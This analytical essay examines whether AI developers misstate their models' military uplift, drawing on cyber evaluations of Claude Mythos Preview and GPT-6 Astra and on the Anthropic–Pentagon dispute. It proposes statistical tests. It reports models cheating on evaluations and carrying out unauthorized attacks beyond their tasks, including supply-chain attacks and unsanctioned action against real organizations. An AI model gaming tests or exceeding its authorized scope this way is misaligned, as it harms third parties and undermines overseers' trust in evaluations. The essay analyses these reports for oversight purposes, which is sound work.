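This is reasonable evidence that armed forces have used poorly tested systems. Like Khlaaf's remarks to the press, it is weaker evidence that developers overstate uplift, because it includes no independent measurement to compare with a developer's estimate. The best evidence for their view of benchmarks came later, from MA-Bench, where models with excellent general scores got at most 62 percent of the military mission analysis items right.

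They also decline to use human performance as the standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That makes sense for deciding whether a system is safe to use, but not for measuring uplift. A model could fail every safety test they describe and still make an army much more powerful. A fast but inaccurate targeting tool might be most useful to an army that doesn't mind hitting the wrong people.

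Khlaaf told The Intercept in 2026 that developers' risk forecasts emphasize "self-beneficial skewed risks". This complaint is partly about which risks developers include. A developer can describe each risk accurately and still mislead by discussing only the risks that make its product sound important. A reader could check a set of forecasts for risks that would put a buyer off, such as mistranslated intercepts or an enemy tampering with training data. If the developer knows about these risks and never forecasts them, the omission supports Khlaaf's complaint.

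### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, made a similar accusation from the opposite political direction. In October 2025, replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic rejected the charge.

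Khlaaf thinks talk of extreme danger helps companies avoid proper scrutiny, while Sacks thinks it helps one company get everyone regulated too heavily. Both could be right about different rules. But neither can use a company's warning alone as evidence, because a company that sincerely believed in the danger would warn of it too.

Sacks charges that Anthropic exaggerates, and that it does so to build a regulatory moat. The rules a company asks for are evidence of whether it wants a moat. California's SB 53, the state law on catastrophic risk, applies its million-dollar penalties only to the largest developers, so it would do little to hold back startups. Anthropic's opposition to the June 2026 export controls on its own models is less informative, because the company would have opposed them whether or not it wanted a moat.

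Pietsch quotes no specific estimate that Sacks considered exaggerated, so outsiders can't test the charge as quoted. Earlier versions of the charge had the same problem. Looking back on 2023, Scientific American published the complaint that AI companies used terms such as "existential risk" to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios, most of which nobody could test. By 2026, though, outsiders could test the danger of hacking, which matters a great deal to armed forces.

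### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it offered access only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure important software. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

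Some people didn't believe the announcement. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wrote that early independent tests suggested the new model might be little more than Anthropic's existing Claude Opus 4.6 model tuned for a handful of benchmarks. He thought people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own products. The announcement also raised the question of false alarms, since a list of discovered flaws doesn't show how many other reports were wrong.

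AISI tested the model the same month on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This large difference, on a test that Anthropic did not run, counts against Newport's suggestion.

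In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

With only ten attempts per version, chance could explain the difference. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18 percent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the improvement at each step may have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each step right 96.3 percent of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and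 98.4 percent of the time to finish six.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI's July paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. Mythos Preview tried in 7.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the records of its published capability tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results.

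Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly answers the question about false alarms. It collects the public evidence on Mythos Preview. One of the clearest cases is curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools.

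Only one of the model's five curl reports was correct, but that share depends on how many flaws there were to find as well as on how many false alarms the model raised. If it had raised the same four false alarms in a program with 100 undiscovered flaws, and found all 100, 96 percent of its reports would have been correct. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms there were. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of the model's real advantages. Because the model is good at building exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

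Epoch AI found much clearer support for Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws than for its claim about finding them. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Twenty-one notable organizations also recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. A developer that attributed the whole rise to the new model would overstate its uplift.

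Anthropic may have been justified in restricting Mythos Preview, although some comparisons with GPT-5.5 suggested otherwise. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI results in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, so critics could reasonably ask why Anthropic's model was too dangerous to sell. According to Epoch AI, some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly ahead. Even so, this doesn't show that danger was Anthropic's only reason for the restriction.

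### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a stronger claim in September, when it said GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

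As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws during training, so it made a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

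OpenAI deserves credit for replacing a test that it suspected was contaminated, and its evidence is much closer to real targets than a simulated office network is. Still, that evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, while OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems. The phrase "expert-led" also leaves some doubt about how much the experts guided the work. A skeptic could reasonably accept that Astra was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws but still want more evidence that it met the definition.

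The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and to limit the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. These drawbacks for the company are evidence against exaggeration. But OpenAI wrote its own definition and applied it to its own model, and limited access may make a product more attractive to the customers who want it most.

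On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target gets from somebody else. The finding fits the claim that Astra is a capable hacker, but it doesn't confirm the Critical rating, because AISI reported how often Astra made unauthorized attacks and the rating concerns what Astra can do against well-defended systems.

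The finding is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI based that statement partly on tests of whether the model stays within its authorized scope. In one of these, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI published its results from another setting less than three weeks after that revision.

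OpenAI may therefore have overstated Astra's obedience more than its skill. A less obedient model would be less useful to an armed force, as well as less safe. A unit that breaks into one network doesn't want its software to attack a second one without orders, because that could reveal the operation or bring another country into the war.

### From a simulated network to a war

The AISI tests of Mythos Preview confirm that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network in simulation when someone directs it to and gives it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. If real defenders had a one in 20 chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that succeeds in 60 percent of attempts without defenders would succeed in about 12 percent (0.6 × 0.95^32). The one-in-20 rate is a guess, but the example shows how much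 active defenders could change the result. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The tests could also make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limited the computation on each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An army with a large budget could let it run longer.

Some attacks have also reached real targets by accident. AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Such incidents suggest that the models' abilities are not just an artifact of simulation, but they provide little evidence about how the models would perform against a military network whose defenders expect an attack.

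None of these tests measured military uplift, because none had a military baseline. A cyber command already employs skilled hackers. If a model takes over a network in one hour and they would have needed 20, the uplift is 19 hours, which might decide a battle or make no difference. The uplift would be larger if the command had far more targets than hackers, since the model could attack networks that the hackers have no time for. Measuring military uplift would also require establishing that taking over the networks changed the fighting, which neither AISI nor Epoch AI tried to do.

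Test results also can't be used to determine why a company publicized them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after the Pentagon had barred its products, while OpenAI announced Astra's rating when it held a classified contract. An accurate warning can also serve as advertising, so both companies could have believed that the public needed a warning while expecting it to bring attention, customers and new regulation. Better evidence of motive would come from internal documents, such as earlier drafts of the announcements or records of who decided to restrict the models and what alternatives they considered.

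## Tests that tell the two biases apart

Outsiders seldom see the internal documents that would show why a developer published an estimate. But they can compare the estimate with other evidence: what the developer told a different audience, what it said before it had a contract, what an independent tester finds, how other companies' estimates turn out, and what the developer says when the answer costs it money. Understatement and overstatement would produce different results in most of these comparisons. Each comparison can mislead, so a finding is much stronger when two or more agree.

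### Compare what different audiences hear

This test uses everything a developer told buyers, regulators and investors about one model's military use. Buyers get contract papers, product pages and demonstrations; regulators get safety reports, testimony and comments on proposed rules; and investors get prospectuses and earnings calls. The statements should all come from the same month because models change quickly, as Claude Mythos Preview did between April and May 2026.

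The next step is to record the five items of a complete claim for each statement: who gains, the task, the baseline, the amount of human checking, and the model version. It helps if one person removes the audience names before another judges how much uplift each statement describes, because a reader who expects a sales pitch will probably read the statement as one.

Suppose a supply plan takes 40 hours by hand. The developer tells the Pentagon that its model cuts this to 16 hours (a 60 percent saving) and tells a regulator that the model cuts it to 26 hours (a 35 percent saving). If the Pentagon's figure leaves out ten hours of checking that the regulator's figure includes, the two figures are consistent. But if checking takes only four hours, the developer should have told the regulator 20 hours, and the other six hours are unexplained.

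Such an unexplained gap means the developer's claims depend on the audience. The test can't detect a developer that gives everyone the same wrong figure, whether too low or too high.

Companies that ask a government for protection from imports have a similar problem, because they want to look unprofitable to the government and profitable to investors. According to Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, private firms manipulated their earnings more in these cases than publicly traded firms, which had a stock price to protect. Godsell, Welker and Zhang found in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* that firms also pushed their earnings down less when they were raising money from investors or lenders.

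If AI developers behave the same way, a low estimate of uplift is more credible from a developer that is selling shares than from one that isn't. But the comparison is imperfect, because a company publishes one set of accounts that the government and investors can both read, while a developer can brief the Pentagon in private.

Private briefings are also the main reason this test can mislead. Outsiders mostly see public statements, which are the most likely to agree with each other because the developer knows every audience can read them. A gap between statements can also have an innocent cause, such as legal caution in a prospectus or sales and safety teams that tested different tasks.

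### Compare estimates before and after a contract

If defense revenue affects a developer's estimates, the estimates should change when the revenue does. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991), an accounting study, shows how to look for such a change. American companies could ask for tariffs or quotas if imports were seriously injuring their industry. The US International Trade Commission considered the industry's profits when it investigated these requests, so low earnings helped the companies' case. The study tested whether the companies made their earnings look lower than they otherwise would have.

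Jennifer Jones studied 23 firms in five industries that the commission investigated between 1980 and 1985. She looked at their accruals, the difference between a company's earnings and the cash it took in. Accruals include sales that customers haven't paid for yet and the yearly wear on factories. Managers have some discretion over them, such as how much to set aside for customers who may never pay.

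Accruals also vary for ordinary reasons. A growing company has more unpaid sales, and a company with many factories records more wear. Jones therefore used each firm's earlier years to estimate its normal accruals:

accruals/*A* = *a*(1/*A*) + *b*(change in revenue/*A*) + *c*(property, plant and equipment/*A*) + error

*A* is the firm's total assets at the start of the year, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers estimated separately for each firm. Jones then used the equation to predict accruals for the investigation period and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. If a steelmaker with $1 billion in assets has predicted accruals of −$40 million and actual accruals of −$65 million, the unexplained part is −$25 million, or −2.5 percent of assets.

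Jones found that accruals in the year the commission completed its investigation were significantly lower than the equation predicted. The firms seem to have lowered their reported earnings while the government was deciding whether to help them.

Other researchers have added checks to this design. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* included a control group of similar firms that weren't under investigation. Unexplained accruals fell at the investigated firms and stayed the same in the control group, so a recession or a change in accounting rules is an unlikely cause. Godsell and colleagues checked whether the bias grew with the incentive. They found more earnings management in cases against countries that bought a lot from the complaining firm's home country. Those countries could retaliate, which may have made the firms feel they needed a stronger case.

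For military uplift, the equation needs a predictor that the developer doesn't control, such as scores on independent benchmarks. Suppose each 10-point benchmark gain across a developer's last several models came with a 6-point increase in the time saving the developer reported for military planning. The developer then wins a contract and releases a model that scores 5 points higher. Its reported saving should go up by about 3 points. If it goes down by 4 instead, the unexplained change is −7 points. As in the antitrust study, the same calculation for a developer whose contracts didn't change would help rule out other causes.

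A developer that understates uplift to protect its sales should report less uplift than predicted once it has a contract, and the gap should shrink if it loses the contract. A developer that overstates uplift to win business should report more than predicted in the months before an award or renewal. Its figures should then fall, unless it is already pursuing the next contract. If defense revenue has no effect, any changes the prediction doesn't explain should be unrelated to contract dates.

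Contract dates can be misleading. HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as starting a month before the Pentagon announced it, and the two sides must have been talking before that. Estimates from a "before" period that includes the negotiations may already be biased. A developer that loses a contract may also lose more than revenue, including access to the military users and data it needed to make good estimates.

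In accounting research, equations like Jones's are often wrong for firms with unusually good or bad results, and firms that ask for import relief are often having a bad year. Developers may likewise win contracts just after an unusually large improvement in their models, when past models are a poor guide to what the next uplift estimate should be.

The biggest difficulty is the small number of developers. Suppose that, without bias, an estimate is equally likely to come out above or below the prediction. The probability that all 23 firms in a study like Jones's would come out below it by chance is about one in 8.4 million (0.5^23). For the four developers with 2025 agreements, it is one in 16. Even this makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the four signed at almost the same time and anything else that happened that summer could have affected all of them.

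Godsell and colleagues concluded that current methods can detect this kind of manipulation where the incentives are clear. A firm seeking a tariff has a clear reason to report low earnings to the government, but an AI developer may have reasons to either overstate or understate uplift.

### Repeat the measurement and compute the signed error

An independent body can also measure the same uplift as the developer. Subtracting the independent estimate from the developer's gives the signed error, which is negative if the developer understated uplift and positive if it overstated it. The history of the Patriot missile shows why the independent measurement needs planning in advance.

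In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at Iraqi Scuds. The Army's Patriot project manager later reported that they had succeeded against about 70 percent of the Scuds they engaged, with rates of over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and over 50 percent in Israel. Richard Davis of the General Accounting Office (GAO) told a congressional subcommittee that the evidence did not support this assessment (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*).

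The project manager had relied on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army official had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed. The official told the GAO that he never meant it as an analysis of performance. In several of the supporting records, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles launched.

The other document was a draft laboratory report that covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. It assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units hadn't looked for any. One engineer had gathered the damage evidence in 24 days, often after people had filled in the craters and taken away the debris. A photograph supposed to show a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

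The success rate also depended on the definition of success. The project manager counted an engagement as successful if the Patriot knocked the warhead off course and it landed outside the protected area. In an Israeli assessment, any explosion on the ground was a failure. The project manager also left out the number of Patriots fired, although crews typically launched two at each target. If at least one of two independent shots succeeds 70 percent of the time, each shot succeeds only about 45 percent of the time (1 − √0.3).

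The GAO reviewed the Army's revised assessment later that year. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed Scud, such as Patriot fragments in the wreckage, in about 9 percent of cases, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. (A summary of the report describes the 9 percent as a share of launches in one place and of engagements in another.)

The 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence that a Patriot destroyed a Scud, but a Patriot may have destroyed one without leaving such evidence. The signed error in the project manager's 70 percent claim could therefore range from +61 points, if only those engagements succeeded, to −30 points, a large understatement, if all of them did. The Army had not collected the data that would have narrowed this range.

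The Patriot's best-known critic also had weak evidence. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, argued that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads, and he relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews. Experts told the GAO that the videos were not a reliable way to count hits or misses, partly because of poor image quality and a lack of depth.

The GAO could show that the Army's figure lacked support, but it couldn't supply a better one. To do more with an AI model, the independent body has to agree with the developer on the task, the baseline, the model version and the definition of success before either sees any results. It should then run the test once with the developer's procedure and once with its own best attempt to elicit the model's capabilities.

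Suppose the developer reports that 60 percent of its model's plans are sound. If the independent body gets 60 percent with the developer's procedure and 75 percent with its own, the signed error is −15 points, and weak elicitation is a likely cause. If the independent body gets 50 percent with both procedures, the signed error is +10 points, and the developer may have chosen easier problems or graded its model's plans generously.

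The test needs a large sample. If 50 of 100 plans are sound, the independent estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the signed error could be anywhere from about 0 to +20. If 10 of 20 plans are sound, the signed error could be anywhere from −12 to +32, which is too wide a range to show whether the developer understated or overstated uplift.

A single error could easily be an innocent mistake, but a series of errors in the same direction is more informative. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and each error were independent, ten errors would all go in the same direction only 1 time in 512. That pattern would be good evidence of bias but not of its cause, since employees who believe strongly in their model could produce it without any defense revenue.

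A weak independent test can also make an accurate developer appear to overstate uplift, if the tester is worse than the developer at getting good results from the model. Limited access makes this more likely. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2025 agreements, Anthropic said that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the government could do much more with the weights than with ordinary access. Without the weights, the government has to test the model through a service that the developer controls.

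### Compare domains and firms

A developer might understate uplift on all tasks because it is cautious, or misjudge it on military tasks because they are hard to test. Researchers can control for both causes by comparing how far estimates were too high or too low for a developer with defense contracts and one without, on military tasks and on other work of similar difficulty.

Suppose an independent body finds these signed errors, in percentage points:

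| Developer | Military tasks | Other tasks | Military minus other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With defense contracts | −12 | −2 | −10 |
| Without defense contracts | −5 | −3 | −2 |

The contractor understates uplift on military tasks by 12 points. It also understates on other tasks, by 2 points, so general caution could explain that much. The remaining 10 points are specific to military tasks. But the developer without contracts also does 2 points worse on military tasks than on other tasks, probably because anyone would find them hard to assess. The difference attributable to the contracts is therefore

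(−12 + 2) − (−5 + 3) = −10 + 2 = −8 points,

which is an understatement. A result of +8 would be an overstatement, and a result near zero would suggest that the contracts made no difference. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The result holds only if, without its contracts, the contractor would have had the same 2-point gap between military and other tasks as the other developer, which may be false. A developer with military customers knows more about their work, which could make its estimates more accurate and hide some of the bias. A developer without contracts may be trying to get one. If it understates military uplift by 4 points for that reason, the true effect of defense revenue on the contractor is −12, but the comparison finds only −8.

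The −8 could also be chance. Suppose the gap between military and other tasks varies among developers for reasons unrelated to contracts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two developers then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and it would be at least 8 points in either direction about a quarter of the time. With that much variation, a study would need about five developers in each group for an average difference of 8 points to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and there may not be that many with comparable models.

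Researchers should also do the calculation separately for uplift to American forces and uplift to enemies. If a developer overstates its model's uplift to American forces by 8 points and understates its uplift to a terrorist group by 8 points, the average error is zero, even though both estimates are wrong.

### Weigh statements by what they cost

A statement that costs the developer money is usually more credible than one that brings money in. To apply this test, a researcher can list the occasions when an estimate lost the developer a sale, delayed a product or led to restrictions, and note whether the estimate was high or low. A high estimate that leads to restrictions is evidence against understatement, while evidence against overstatement comes from low estimates that lose sales, for example if a developer tells the Pentagon that its model isn't good enough for a job the Pentagon wants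 to pay for.

A developer that habitually understates uplift will avoid reporting high figures when they would bring restrictions, while one that habitually overstates it will avoid reporting low figures when they would lose sales. Because these omissions are hard to notice, researchers can look for cases where independent results supported a figure against the developer's interest and check whether the developer reported such a figure.

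A developer's loss from a statement is evidence of sincerity only if the developer expected it. If a government unexpectedly restricts a model after the developer has praised it, the loss is weak evidence of whether the praise was sincere. The loss must also outweigh any benefit from the statement, because developers accept some losses to build their reputations.

Suppose a developer delays a model for a month, losing $100 million in sales, and announces that the model is dangerously good at attacking military networks. If the publicity brings in $30 million of new business, the developer loses $70 million and has no financial reason to make the announcement unless the danger is real. If the publicity is worth $150 million, the developer gains $50 million whether or not the danger is real. For a company as valuable as Anthropic, even a tiny rise in the share price would be worth that much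 to shareholders.

A developer's announcement of a danger is weaker evidence if the developer would often announce one that isn't real. Suppose a reader initially thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or not, and the developer always announces a real one. If the developer would also announce a danger 10 percent of the time when there is none, the announcement raises the probability that the danger is real to 91 percent. If it would do so 80 percent of the time because it benefits from the publicity, the probability rises only to 56 percent.

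The kind of reputation the developer wants also matters. A reputation for powerful models benefits it as soon as people believe the announcement, but a reputation for honesty does so only if later tests confirm the announcement. A developer that expects thorough independent testing therefore has a reason to tell the truth, even if it sees the cost as an investment. If nobody can check the announcement, the same cost is much weaker evidence that it is true.

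A short, heavily publicized release delay suggests that the developer mainly wants to look powerful. A claim of military uplift is more credible if the developer made it privately to an official who could restrict the product.

### Who could run the tests

The Pentagon has the military tasks, trained staff and security clearances that most outside researchers lack. But as the customer, it also has its own interest in the results. The 70 percent figure for the Patriot came from an office of the Army, which used the missile. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because lawmakers feared they weren't getting an independent view of how weapons performed.

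Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office in May 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO audit, reports a reduction from 126 authorized civilian positions, not all of them filled, to 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a planned cut of about half, from 94 staff, including military personnel, to 46. According to the audit, staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

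The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellations. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs in a fast-track process for new weapons. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify a case where this had happened. In its letter to Congress in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the GAO asked whether the office needs explicit requirements to oversee fast-track and classified programs. An AI model that the Pentagon buys under a prototype agreement could easily go without this kind of testing.

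Outsiders now see less of the office's work too. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers need a Defense Department access card to see the reports the office used to publish. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. This is itself a claim of military uplift, but the official did not say how much more an enemy could learn with AI than its analysts could by reading the same reports.

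The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff is also very small. The division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to another GAO finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which signed the 2025 agreements. The division's cross-department working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive when the Pentagon announced those agreements.

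### The limits of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

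These assessments could help the government calculate signed errors for developers' claims about hacking. They won't help with claims about planning, targeting or intelligence analysis, because the order covers only cyber capabilities. The order also doesn't require a comparison between hackers with a model and hackers without one, so an assessment may show what a model can do but not its military uplift.

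The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public has no right to see them. Officials could release results that support the Pentagon's purchases and keep the others classified. Outsiders would then see a biased sample even if every test was accurate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if 30 days is too short to identify the risks. It also describes a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order. The memorandum tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the government is assessing models that it has also been directed to use.

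The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy group, proposes separating the people who test models from the people who decide which models meet the standard (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). The NSA now helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would test the models, and the NSA director would still make the final decision. FAS suggests a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million, less than the yearly ceiling of one developer's 2025 agreement.

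FAS argues that these centers have no stake in the result because the developers don't fund them. But the Pentagon would pay for their work, so it could still influence what they publish. When Hegseth cut the testing office in 2025, the Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for it, CBS News reported. A different part of the same institute is on the list of possible assessors. After those cuts, a center might hesitate to publish a result that the Pentagon dislikes. Congress could reduce the pressure by funding the tests separately and requiring an unclassified summary of every result.

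### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four possibilities. In the "audience-dependent" column, the developer gives buyers high figures and regulators low ones. In the "no effect" column, defense revenue doesn't affect the estimates, but something else might, so a signed error alone can't show whether defense revenue biased them.

| Test | Understatement | Overstatement | Audience-dependent claims | No effect |
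| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different audiences, same month | Everyone hears the same low figure | Everyone hears the same high figure | Buyers hear a higher figure than regulators for the same task and version | Everyone hears the same figure |
| Before and after a contract | Figures fall below the prediction after a win and recover after a loss | Figures exceed the prediction before an award or renewal, then fall back | Figures for buyers and regulators move apart around contract dates | Unexplained changes don't follow contract dates |
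| Signed error | Negative | Positive | Positive for buyers' figures, negative for regulators' | Zero on average, unless something else biases the estimates |
| Domains and firms | Negative difference, such as −8 points | Positive difference | Positive with buyers' figures, negative with regulators' | Near zero |
| Costly statements | Developer avoids high figures that would bring restrictions | Developer avoids low figures that would lose sales | Developer avoids both by changing the figure for each audience | Developer makes both kinds when the evidence calls for them |

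## The tests applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is unusually useful for these tests. It led to a lawsuit that made public some of what Anthropic had told the Pentagon in private. Anthropic also lost its Pentagon business because of the dispute, in the same week that OpenAI won more.

### The dispute

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce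 them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two from December to March. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause.

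Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what national defense requires.

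Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, under two laws.

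Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different conclusions. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the second law doesn't require hostile intent, so even a well-meaning supplier can be a risk. The dissenting judge thought the law does require hostile intent.

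On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He noted that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

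### Unreliable for weapons, useful for planning

Amodei called frontier models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. In the same statement, he wrote that the military used Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that the technology had "substantial value" for the armed forces.

The two claims don't conflict, because a model can be useful to someone who checks its work and still be unfit to act alone, like the planning aid that was right 95 percent of the time. But Amodei gave no error rate for either kind of work, so outsiders can't check whether he assumed the same rate for both.

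Cyber operations are harder to reconcile with the reliability claim. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, in which an AI agent may take many steps before a person reviews its work. If frontier models are too unreliable to choose a missile's target on their own, a buyer should ask how closely people supervise them when they choose targets on a network. A mistake there will usually kill fewer people, which may justify a lower standard, but Amodei didn't say what standard he would apply.

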